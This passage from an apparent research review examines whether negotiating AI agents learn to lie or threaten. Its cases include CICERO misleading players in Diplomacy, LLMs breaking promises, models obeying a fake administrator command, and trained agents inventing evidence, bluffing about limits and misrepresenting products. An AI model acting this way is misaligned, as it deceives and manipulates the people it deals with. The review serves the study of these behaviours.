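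This labelling model then labelled all the messages, including the lies. A false promise to stay out of Norway would ideally get the label "stays out of Norway", so even lies could teach the dialogue model to write messages that matched their labels. Only the labelling model was restricted to the "truthful" subset, although *AI Deception* describes CICERO as trained on it. During play, the planner's intent replaces the label. Before any filtering, experts judged 93 per cent of the resulting messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version without intents.

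To remove the remaining contradictions, one filter discards a message if sending it would make CICERO's planned orders look less likely. It caught 65 per cent of contradictory messages in a test, although the test set contained only 20 of them.

Another filter screens out messages likely to hurt CICERO's score, even honest ones. For example, telling Germany which German territories CICERO is about to attack would be honest but foolish. CICERO drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would act after each one, and estimates its own score in each case. If the estimates differ enough, which the researchers expected about 15 per cent of the time, CICERO discards the three drafts with the lowest estimates and picks at random from the rest.

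Together, these measures tie each message to what CICERO plans for itself and the recipient when it writes the message. CICERO can still leave things out, and the measures do little to control what it says about a third player or itself. When a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told another player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions.

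CICERO also has weak control over its promises about later turns. Its planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and an imitation model predicts what might come next, so an offer of support next year is based on what people tend to do in similar positions.

CICERO can also change its plan after making a promise, without telling the other player. It chooses the orders with the highest value of

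expected score + 0.003 × ln(p)

where p is the probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. Suppose CICERO has promised to stay out of the Channel, and the imitation model now gives staying out a probability of 90 per cent and entering 1 per cent. The second term favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. CICERO breaks its word if doing so raises its expected score by more than that, on a scale where the average player scores 0.143. A promise therefore counts for something, but a moderately good opportunity outweighs it.

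### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022 against 82 people who didn't know one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 per cent, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

Honesty doesn't seem to have hurt CICERO's results much, at least against other programs. A version with no intents or filters scored 14.5 per cent against six copies of CICERO, almost exactly an equal share among seven players. That comparison removes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, and Bakhtin and colleagues warn that games between bots are a poor guide to the value of dialogue.

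### The dispute over deception

*AI Deception* calls CICERO "an expert liar". In its main example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a German invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

Meta's researchers had said that CICERO would never intentionally backstab an ally. Mike Lewis, who worked on both CICERO and the 2017 agents, said that CICERO's messages match its current plan, but that the plan sometimes changes. *AI Deception* replies that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea episode, because CICERO had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England.

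The order of events makes an ordinary change of mind hard to believe, but CICERO's design allows other explanations. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers ran its conversation with each player on a separate machine, so it may have been using different plans with Germany and England. The message to England could also have contradicted CICERO's plan and passed the filter, which missed about a third of contradictions in testing. And the promise was conditional on an invasion, but an intent can't express a condition. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to see the intent behind the message to England as well as the transcript.

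Whatever the cause, CICERO misled England. *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, and doesn't require the system to have intentions. The paper also calls the episode "premeditated", which is a stronger claim. CICERO evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves, so it couldn't deliberately build trust to exploit several turns later. Within a single turn, though, its score filter could favour a message that left England exposed.

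In another example, CICERO broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when asked why, said it had expected Russia to attack first. Such cases show that CICERO gave false assurances, but not how often, or whether it did so more than the people it played against.

### Did CICERO break its word more than people do?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared what players planned, said and did in 24 new games, with more than 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they faced bots, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The researchers recorded everyone's planned moves before the talks.

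| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| People to CICERO | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% | 7.0% |

CICERO broke commitments about half as often per message as people did with each other, and it was about half as persuasive. These rates don't fit the description "expert liar" well. However, the method for detecting broken commitments was crude. Experts judged about half of the flagged cases they checked to be false alarms. The method also looked only for specific moves, so it would miss a false offer of alliance. CICERO also wrote more messages than people did, so a lower rate per message doesn't necessarily mean fewer broken commitments per game.

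People still distrusted CICERO, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. But they were bad at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in the messages people sent each other. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to help by flagging likely deceptive proposals, using what CICERO learned from self-play.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. Its advantage came mostly from tactics. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, the most useful form of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could have been due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

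### Honest threats

A rule against lying forbids bluffed threats, such as a lamp buyer's threat to post reviews it would never post, but allows threats that the speaker means. In the earlier example based on Nash's model, Party A could gain from its threat without saying anything false. Honesty may even make the threat more effective, because a listener who knows that the speaker never lies has no reason to doubt what it says.

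CICERO's planner can't represent a conditional threat. An intent contains one set of orders for CICERO and one for the recipient, followed by a single forecast of later turns. It has no branches, so it can't express "If you enter the Channel, I will attack Brest, and otherwise I will leave you alone." Because all players move at once, a threatened response to a move would have to come on a later turn, and CICERO doesn't plan its later turns.

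CICERO's dialogue model could still write threats. It had learned from millions of messages between players, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found it useful to add "threaten" and "warn" to the vocabulary they used to label such messages. A filter for offensive language might catch an abusive threat, but CICERO's developers designed it to allow ordinary talk of attacks. If CICERO was planning to attack Brest, a conditional threat to do so could also pass the check for contradictions.

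However, CICERO would have little reason to carry out a threat that hurt its own position, because it looks for the best available orders every turn. It would usually drop an attack on Brest that would lower its score. But if attacking would raise its score, it would probably attack no matter what France did, and the message would be a warning by Schelling's definition. CICERO can't make sincere threats mainly because its planner can't commit to a costly response, so an equally honest agent that could commit would be able to make them.

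The absence test is less useful in Diplomacy than in a sale, because any attack leaves its target worse off than if the attacker had never been in the game, and attacking is a normal way to gain points. Identifying threats in Diplomacy therefore depends mostly on the willingness test.

In one example from the CICERO paper, CICERO plays France and offers England a truce. It withdraws its fleet if England accepts and attacks Edinburgh if England angrily refuses. The attack looks like punishment for refusing, but CICERO also estimated about a 90 per cent chance that England would attack after the refusal, so attacking first may simply have been its best move. CICERO has no explicit rule for punishing people, unlike some Diplomacy agents that DeepMind designed to punish broken agreements. It may still have learned some vengeful habits from people through its imitation model.

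The score filter is the one place where CICERO's expected score could favour a threatening message. If people in the recorded games tended to back down after similar messages, CICERO would predict that the recipient would too, and would estimate a higher score for the message. But the filter only removes the worst drafts, and its choices don't train the dialogue model, so a successful threat wouldn't make CICERO threaten more often in later games.

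The examples in the paper show little sign of threats. In one, CICERO, as England, offers to support France into Belgium and says "otherwise I'll probably poke Hol", meaning Holland. This is phrased as a threat, but a move on Holland would mainly be a problem for Germany. In another, CICERO, as France, bargains firmly to keep Tunis. When Turkey objects, CICERO helpfully points out that Turkey could take Rome instead and explains how, and Turkey agrees.

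Neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report how many threats CICERO made. The game-log extracts in *AI Deception* contain lies and broken promises but no threats. Even a complete count would be weak evidence of whether a payoff reward teaches agents to threaten. Meta's researchers rewarded CICERO's planner for winning practice games that had no messages, so the reward could not reinforce threats.

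### Language models playing Diplomacy

General language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave them a written description of the board and let them negotiate. This set-up has no equivalent of CICERO's intents, which tie a model's messages to its orders. For each of four models, the researchers used GPT-4o to find the model's promises in eight games and check whether its next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

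| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Duffy and colleagues call these "betrayal rates" and suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could explain much of this pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write a valid order. Models often got support orders wrong, and the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The GPT-4o judges also agreed with each other only moderately. These percentages cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

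Staying on good terms with other players may have held back OpenAI's o3, which remained popular even as its army grew. When Duffy and colleagues removed all communication, o3's lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points, which could have been chance, to 3.1. This fits their earlier suspicion that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies.

The study has more evidence on hostile language than on threats. A program that detects emotion in text rated Qwen3's messages as increasingly aggressive over the game, while those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small stayed mild. Such a program could rate an angry complaint as more aggressive than a calm ultimatum. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses finer categories, such as compliments, reassurance and building rapport. One category covers plans, thoughts and goals about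 moves, which fits both a threat to attack and an offer to help.

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily models could persuade each other. They put one model in charge of Turkey, made every other power its enemy, and told it to improve those relationships by a particular method. Mistral Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey succeeded 31 per cent.

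Threats weren't among the six methods, but a model that obeys a fake command might also give in to an empty threat.

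## Self-play with feedback from AI critics and simulated audiences

Developers can use language models to judge negotiators as well as to play them. One model may coach another between rounds, or play a customer who chooses between two sales pitches. The negotiator learns from the coach's advice or the customer's choices, sometimes without any score for the deal itself. Its payoffs can still rise, but what it learns depends on what the judging model recommends, prefers or accepts as true.

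### Coaching between rounds

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Fu, Khot and colleagues had two language models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. A third model, the critic, read the conversation and gave one of the players three suggestions for getting a better price. A fourth model judged whether the players had reached a deal.

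In the next round, the player's prompt contained the critic's suggestions and the transcripts of its earlier rounds. Its opponent, GPT-3.5, had no memory of those rounds. The researchers never changed any model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so deleting the text from the prompt would have removed everything the player had learned.

One round of the critic's advice raised sellers' average prices by $0.77 for GPT-3.5, $1.24 for Claude Instant and $1.58 for Claude 1.3. Suggestions picked at random from ten the researchers had written worked about as well, so tailoring the advice to each conversation may have added little.

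Buyers were harder to improve. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, cut the average price they paid by 50 cents or less, while Claude 1.3 cut it by $1.20 and GPT-4 by $3.00. Two other models were unsuitable. Cohere's model refused $10 for the balloon and then accepted $8, and AI21's model kept its old strategy whatever the critic advised. Only GPT-4 kept improving through all five rounds.

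Better prices came with more failed talks, for both buyers and sellers. The average price excludes failed talks, so it overstates the benefit of the advice. If the balloon is worth $10 to the seller, the advice raised GPT-3.5's gain per sale from $6.26 to $7.03, but an 11 per cent fall in the number of deals would cancel that out.

### What the critics advised

Critics told sellers to stress how rare and special the balloon was, build rapport, name a high price before offering a slightly lower one, and propose splitting a small difference. They told buyers to seem surprised or disappointed by a counteroffer and to pause before replying. One buyer followed the last suggestion by typing the word "pause" and then accepted $13.

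Some of the critics' advice was to apply pressure by creating a sense of urgency, being willing to walk away, or telling the buyer that other people were interested. None of the examples in the paper recommends threatening to harm the other side, but they are only a handful out of thousands of suggestions, and Fu and colleagues didn't count how often critics recommended each tactic.

The advice to mention other interested buyers was advice to bluff, because the game had only one buyer. Players also invented their own bluffs. A buyer whose critic had advised it to seem disappointed said it had seen a similar balloon in another shop for $14. A seller said $15 would not even cover its costs. As the paper describes the game, there is no other shop and the seller has no costs.

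Unlike a numerical reward, a critic could suggest a threat the player had never tried, or advise against one that had just worked. In this experiment, each critic was the same general assistant model as the player it coached, which may be why the advice reads like a negotiation handbook.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

An agent can also act as its own critic. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives a negotiator the prices and rewards from its earlier talks and asks it to reflect on them and improve. The prompt doesn't recommend any particular tactic.

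Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents compete for contracts. GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner, but could not check the bidders' claims. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. When the agents were given no guidance on honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Both figures also rose for the other five models.

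Ying and colleagues conclude that competition pushes agents toward deception. But the agents already told at least one falsehood in 84 per cent or more of their sessions before any revision, so the extra lies may explain only part of the extra wins.

Agents that revised their instructions with honesty as a goal also did well, and Gemini won every contract this way. But about 40 per cent of Gemini's turns contained a falsehood, and it made more false claims per session than when it revised without guidance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done. The model that audited the bids counted lies but not threats.

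### Training on the best conversations

Later experiments made the lessons permanent by changing the models' weights. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 play the 2017 "Deal or No Deal" game 500 times, then trained the model to imitate the players whose scores were above average. They repeated this up to ten times.

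The model's average score against its own copy rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and its score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Most of the improvement came from learning to complete the game. Before training, 13 per cent of its games with people ended in a valid agreement, and afterwards 77 per cent did. In the games with people that ended in agreement, scores did not trend upward over the rounds of training.

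The model also became more accurate. GPT-4 checked for messages that lied about an item's value, made an impossible proposal or contradicted an earlier agreement, and their share fell from 27 to 6 per cent. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception reported in 2017. However, their measure combines lies with mistakes, so the share could have fallen because the model learned the rules, even if it lied as often as before.

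They also rewarded each player for its own points minus the other player's. A model trained this way learned to reach agreements with a copy of itself but routinely failed to do so with people, and it did not improve against GPT-4. Rewarding relative scores can favour threats of harm, but the only harm a player can threaten in this game is refusing a deal.

Imitating above-average conversations could make threats more common even if they lower the average payoff. Suppose 60 per cent of conversations with a threat score above average, compared with half of those without one. The researchers would then keep a larger share of the threatening conversations. If 1 per cent of conversations contained a threat at first, and the model copied its training examples in proportion, about 6 per cent would contain one after ten rounds. Threats would spread just as fast even if the other 40 per cent ended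 in disaster, because the method discards every below-average conversation, however bad the result.

A developer can also replace the payoff with a score based on human judgments. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, proposed feedback of this kind, and the group developed it further in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). In the later version, 180 online workers compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a formula to their choices:

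score = 1.01 × share of surplus + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match with the wanted item

The first term is the same as the lamp buyer's score. The second is how far the price falls from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between that opening price and the seller's cost. If the lamp's seller opens at 70, a buyer who pays 50 scores about 2.2 and one who pays 45 scores about 2.6.

This formula predicted the workers' choices better than profit alone did. Oh and colleagues report that using the score in prompts and using it for fine-tuning both raised the rate of deals. The workers read whole conversations, but the formula includes only prices and items. It has no term for any dislike they had of threats, and a threat that lowered the price from 50 to 45 would raise the score by 0.4.

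### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience. In the sales task, the model was told to write two pitches for the same product and stay true to its description. Twenty simulated shoppers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the product they would buy.

In one version of the training, the model learned to reproduce the pitch that most shoppers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before it. In another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and posts for simulated social-media users.

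After training with text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9 per cent of sales contests, 54.9 per cent of election contests and 52.4 per cent of social-media contests. The figures for Qwen were 50.5, 53.0 and 57.5 per cent.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

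| Task | Content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper emphasizes relative increases, which look large when the starting rate is low. For example, the 39.6 per cent rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables show that these figures come from different training methods. The method with the slightly larger sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

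The check for disinformation flagged only numbers and quantitative claims that were not in the source. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would miss a false story without numbers and would flag a correct figure from elsewhere. The check for misrepresentation was broader and caught a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

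The results also depended on the simulated audience. In the main experiment, its members had short biographies, some based on fictional characters. When El and Zou gave them only an age, sex, education, income and an urban or rural home, the models still learned to win. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

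El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The gain in appeal carried over to people, but the comparisons don't show whether the pitches they preferred were the misleading ones. The statistical test also treats every choice as independent, although all 925 came from 38 participants, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

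The study also has no control model trained on randomly chosen pitches. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it less accurate whichever pitches the researchers select. Comparing a control with the model trained on the audience's preferred pitches would show how much of the rise in inaccuracy came from selecting for approval.

The study is still reasonable evidence that training for competitive success can increase misleading content, even when the instructions call for accuracy. But none of its five checks covers threats, and the tasks give the writer little reason to make any. The shopper reads two pitches and picks a product, so a seller who threatened the shopper would probably lose the sale.

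### A juror who believes the evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) looked for threats. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the 1674 to 1913 trial records of London's Old Bailey court. Another model played the juror and, after each of three speeches, estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that estimate, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

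The smaller prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's estimate of guilt, which began at 10 per cent, by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards. The number of facts it invented rose from about one per case to more than six. In one theft case, a trained prosecutor invented a written confession and a surveillance video from a pub. Trained models also invented more claims in a separate task in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house.

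The juror's instructions probably encouraged prosecutors to invent evidence. They said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence presented was true. The sceptical juror was also told to demand overwhelming proof. Inventing a confession was an effective way to persuade such a juror, and prosecutors trained against the sceptical juror invented evidence more often than those trained against a neutral one.

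The models may have made up some claims unintentionally. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own made-up claims were true, the models accepted some of them, and training made them worse at recognizing the false ones.

The researchers checked for 11 objectionable strategies, including threats, which were not among the six the models used most. They found more "coercive" strategies after training, but this category includes telling the juror what to believe, as in "I urge you to update your belief". They also defined threats broadly, as any use of "negative consequences" to influence someone, which could include a warning. A prosecutor has little to threaten a juror with, so the result is weak evidence of whether a buyer who could damage a shop's reputation would threaten to do so.

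In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward business goals did not clearly increase deception. The rate rose by two percentage points, which was within the normal variation. Wei and colleagues trained for 100 steps on a different task, so either the length of training or the task could explain the difference in results.

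### Approval and giving way

An audience can reward a message by approving of it or by giving in to it. An undetected lie can win both approval and concessions. A threat is easier to recognize, so a supplier may resent it but still lower the price.

Training an agent to win approval should therefore discourage threats more than it discourages convincing lies, whereas training it to win concessions could encourage both. So the increases in deception found by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues are a poor guide to whether the same models would learn to threaten a bargaining partner.

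A developer could test the judging model before training begins. If the judge is a simulated supplier, the developer could send it the same request with and without a threat and compare the prices it accepts. If the judge is a critic, the developer could show it a conversation in which a threat worked and see whether it advises the player to threaten again.

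## Reinforcement learning on deal payoffs in language models

In 2026, several groups trained language models by rewarding them for the value of the deals they reached. These experiments come closest to testing whether such training teaches agents to threaten, because the agents write free text and start from models trained on text that includes threats. The agents learned to open with extreme offers, concede slowly and claim limits they did not have. No group reported that an agent learned to threaten harm, but none counted threats.

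The table compares four of these experiments. All four sets of agents could write whatever they liked alongside their formal moves.

| Study | Agent in training | What a deal earns it | Practice partner | Formal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Buyer | Its share of the surplus | The untrained model, playing the seller | Offer, reject, accept, quit |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | Seller facing three buyers | Its profit, divided by the gap between cost and list price | Buyers from the experiment above, after training | Choose a buyer, offer, accept, quit |
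| Hua and colleagues | Agents for six separate tasks | Its payoff, rescaled for each task | Not named | Propose, reject, accept and, in some tasks, walk away |
| *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* | Seller of contracts with many terms | Its payoff, from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Counteroffer, accept |

Agents usually score 0 when they fail to agree. The contract seller instead loses 0.3, so even the worst possible contract is better for it than no deal.

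### A reward curve centred on a fair deal

Hua and colleagues use a curved score, which they call SocialRL's difficulty-aware reward, for tasks with several issues. A payoff of 60 per cent of the maximum may be excellent when the two sides want the same things and poor when they don't, so the score compares the agent's payoff with what a fair and efficient deal would have given it. If z is the agent's payoff and m is its payoff from the fair deal, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

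r = (s(z) − s(0)) / (s(1) − s(0)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/0.2))

If the fair deal would give the agent 0.6, a payoff of 0.4 scores 0.27, 0.6 scores 0.54, and 0.8 scores 0.82. Improvements in payoff raise the score most near the fair deal.

An agent that could take the fair deal for a certain payoff of 0.6 might hold out for 0.8 and risk getting 0. If the score were simply the payoff, holding out would be worthwhile when it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. On the curve, the threshold is 66 per cent, so the reference to fairness makes this gamble slightly more attractive.

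For price negotiations, Hua and colleagues use a straight-line score, much like the lamp buyer's.

### From low offers to firm limits

The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues went through four phases. Before training, it opened close to its budget. During the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower, which raised its score. By about update 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept refusing, talks ran longer, and the share ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered. From update 30 to update 60 its opening offers fell again, but about 90 per cent of talks still ended in a sale. Over the whole run, its average score on the test products rose from 0.01 to 0.77.

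Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "sophisticated" persuasion, but they didn't measure which arguments the buyer used or whether those arguments influenced the seller's decisions. The buyer may also have learned how long this particular seller would hold out, since each side had at most six turns.

The trained buyer's score dropped to 0.41 against a seller played by gpt-5.4-high-reasoning, a much stronger model that it had not faced in training. But the score of gpt-5.4-high-reasoning as a buyer fell by a similar proportion against the same seller, from 0.40 to 0.18, so the trained buyer had learned more than the habits of one partner.

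The sale described earlier, in which a buyer with $56 to spend claimed a $30 limit, shows how these tactics are used together. The product was a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. The buyer opened at $10, saying it was "really tight on budget", and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. When the buyer moved to $25, the seller asked for $35. The buyer then claimed its $30 limit, with an offer it described in its private reasoning as "a strong pressure point".

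In its private reasoning before accepting, the seller mentioned both its profit margin and the buyer's cap on its offer. The bluff therefore seems to have helped, but perhaps by only $5, because the seller had already named $30 before asking for $35.

The seller was bluffing too. It would still have made a profit at $25, and nobody had trained it to bargain. When the same untrained model played the buyer, it revealed its maximum of $56 to the seller and then paid that amount.

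The buyer's opening line probably came from its instructions, which include a sample reply where a buyer says it is "tight on budget" and asks for an apple at $10 instead of $15. The trained buyer used almost the same words, and the same $10, for a cologne listed at $70. Training seems to have taught it that a line it had already been shown works well. If the sample reply had contained a threat, the buyer might have learned to use that instead.

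Training on deal payoffs doesn't always make an agent tougher. Dirk Bergemann and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model to bargain over a single price, first on synthetic negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. According to *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the reinforcement stage recovered deals the agents had been losing but reduced the surplus they captured. An agent that starts too stubborn can raise its score by conceding more often.

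### Commitments, bluffs and invented prices

Hua and colleagues provide the best evidence on how payoff training changes an agent's language. They trained a small model separately on six tasks. For four of them, they counted the messages containing courteous phrases and those containing firm ones, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable". Those four tasks were dividing camping supplies, playing the 2017 "Deal or No Deal" game, haggling over used goods, and agreeing on a job's salary and other terms.

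| Task | Firm messages, before → after training | Courteous messages, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Camping supplies | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |
| Used goods | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
| Job interview | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |

Firm language increased in three tasks, while courtesy increased or stayed about the same. Hua and colleagues call the result "polite commitment". In the camping task, for example, the trained agent would insist on at least two packages of food and give up the supplies it needed least.

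The agents for used goods and job interviews had imitation training before reinforcement learning. In the job task, the share of firm messages rose from 2 to 7 per cent after imitation and to 43 per cent after reinforcement, which suggests that the payoff reward caused most of the change. The reward doesn't favour firm phrases in every game, however. In "Deal or No Deal", an agent trained only by imitation used firm language in 23 per cent of its messages, compared with 2 per cent for one trained only by reinforcement.

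A firm refusal isn't a threat under the absence test, though it may be a bluff. The contract seller in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* scores more from any contract than from no deal, so if it called an offer final, it would have no payoff reason to stick to it.

The share of the used-goods buyer's messages that compared the price with similar items also rose, from 4 to 30 per cent. The simulation contains no information about other items, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer made up some of these comparisons. The increase came during imitation training, before the buyer was rewarded for the deal, and reinforcement learning then shifted it toward firm limits. The invented comparisons are therefore evidence that a trained negotiator may deceive, but weaker evidence that the payoff reward taught it to.

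The reward had a clearer effect on secrecy. In Marketplace, another price task, 62 per cent of the buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay before training, and almost none did afterwards. Keeping these figures private is neither a lie nor a threat, and most clients would want their agent to do it.

### A seller with real rivals to mention

The seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* has more leverage than the other agents because it can sell to any of three buyers. Each buyer has a different budget and can't see the seller's conversations with the others. The seller can send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it has to choose which buyers to pursue. The buyers' opening offers don't reveal their budgets, because the researchers fixed every opening offer at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price.

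The seller first learned not to sell below cost. It then learned to complete more sales, but at little profit. After about 30 training updates, it began to find the buyer with the largest budget and hold out for a high price. In testing, it made 99.5 per cent of its sales to that buyer and kept 70 per cent of the gap between cost and list price. Its average score was 0.58, compared with 0.12 for gpt-5.1-high-reasoning.

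In one sale, a stroller bag had a list price of $34.99 and had cost the seller $18.75. The trained seller told the highest bidder, "I cannot accept less than list price," and then told another buyer that it couldn't go below $34.99. It accepted when the highest bidder raised its bid to $32.50, so the limit it had stated was false.

Neither message mentioned a rival bid. The seller used its outside options by moving from one buyer to another and comparing their responses.

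The seller could have mentioned rival buyers, truthfully or not. Before each message, the software shows the seller every standing bid, while each buyer sees only its own conversation, so a buyer told "someone else has offered $30" can't check. A researcher could easily check such claims against the list of bids, but the measures used to track the seller's training cover prices, deals and the choice of buyer. They don't show whether the seller learned to report real bids, invent them or keep quiet about them.

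### Where the gains come from

A trained negotiator can earn more by increasing the surplus or by taking a larger share of it. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* separates the two. Its contracts include terms such as price, where the parties want opposite things, and terms such as a service plan, where a trade may benefit both. The researchers trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and tested them with buyers they had not faced in training.

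The table shows how average payoffs changed after training, counting only talks where both the trained and untrained seller reached a deal. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model. The researchers used one standard rate for every model size and also tried higher ones. Small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Seller's size (billion weights) and learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Joint welfare |
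|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, standard | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5, tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12, tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31, tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3, ten times | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

At the standard rate, the buyer's loss was 88 per cent of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93 per cent for the 31-billion-parameter model. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was only about half the seller's gain, and joint welfare rose. All these sellers had the same kind of reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine how much they take from the buyer. However, the researchers trained each version only once and chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the difference between the rates might not appear again.

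The two largest sellers made most of their gains on price and similar terms, probably in part because they learned to name terms in their first message. At the tripled rate, the 31-billion model did this in almost every negotiation, compared with 26 per cent before training. It asked for more than it eventually got, which is ordinary hard bargaining.

The 12-billion-parameter seller could still be friendly. In one sale, the buyer offered $40,000 for a car. The seller thanked the buyer for keeping the premium interior and agreed to the price if the deal also included an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer accepted the plan but not the accessories, and they closed the deal.

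When price is the only issue, a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. Liu and colleagues' buyer created some value by completing more purchases, 92 per cent instead of 73. But its share of the surplus in those purchases rose so much that the sellers' average share of the available surplus, counting failed talks as 0, fell from about 56 per cent to 15 per cent. The multi-buyer seller could be more useful, because finding the buyer who valued the product most increases the surplus itself.

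A buyer's loss doesn't indicate whether a threat, a bluff or an extreme opening offer caused it.

### What transfers to other tasks

An agent that learned to threaten in one kind of negotiation might also do so in others. Hua and colleagues tested how training on each of their six tasks affected scores on the other five, but they didn't test whether threatening transferred.

Gains transferred best between similar tasks. Training on used goods raised the score in Marketplace, the other price task, from 0.17 to 0.49, and training on Marketplace raised the used-goods score from 0.32 to 0.50. In both tasks, the agent had to stop revealing its limit and start with a low offer.

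Training on the job interview brought smaller improvements in four of the other tasks. Training on a calendar task, in which the agent negotiates a meeting time, reduced the used-goods score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-interview score from 0.48 to 0.31.

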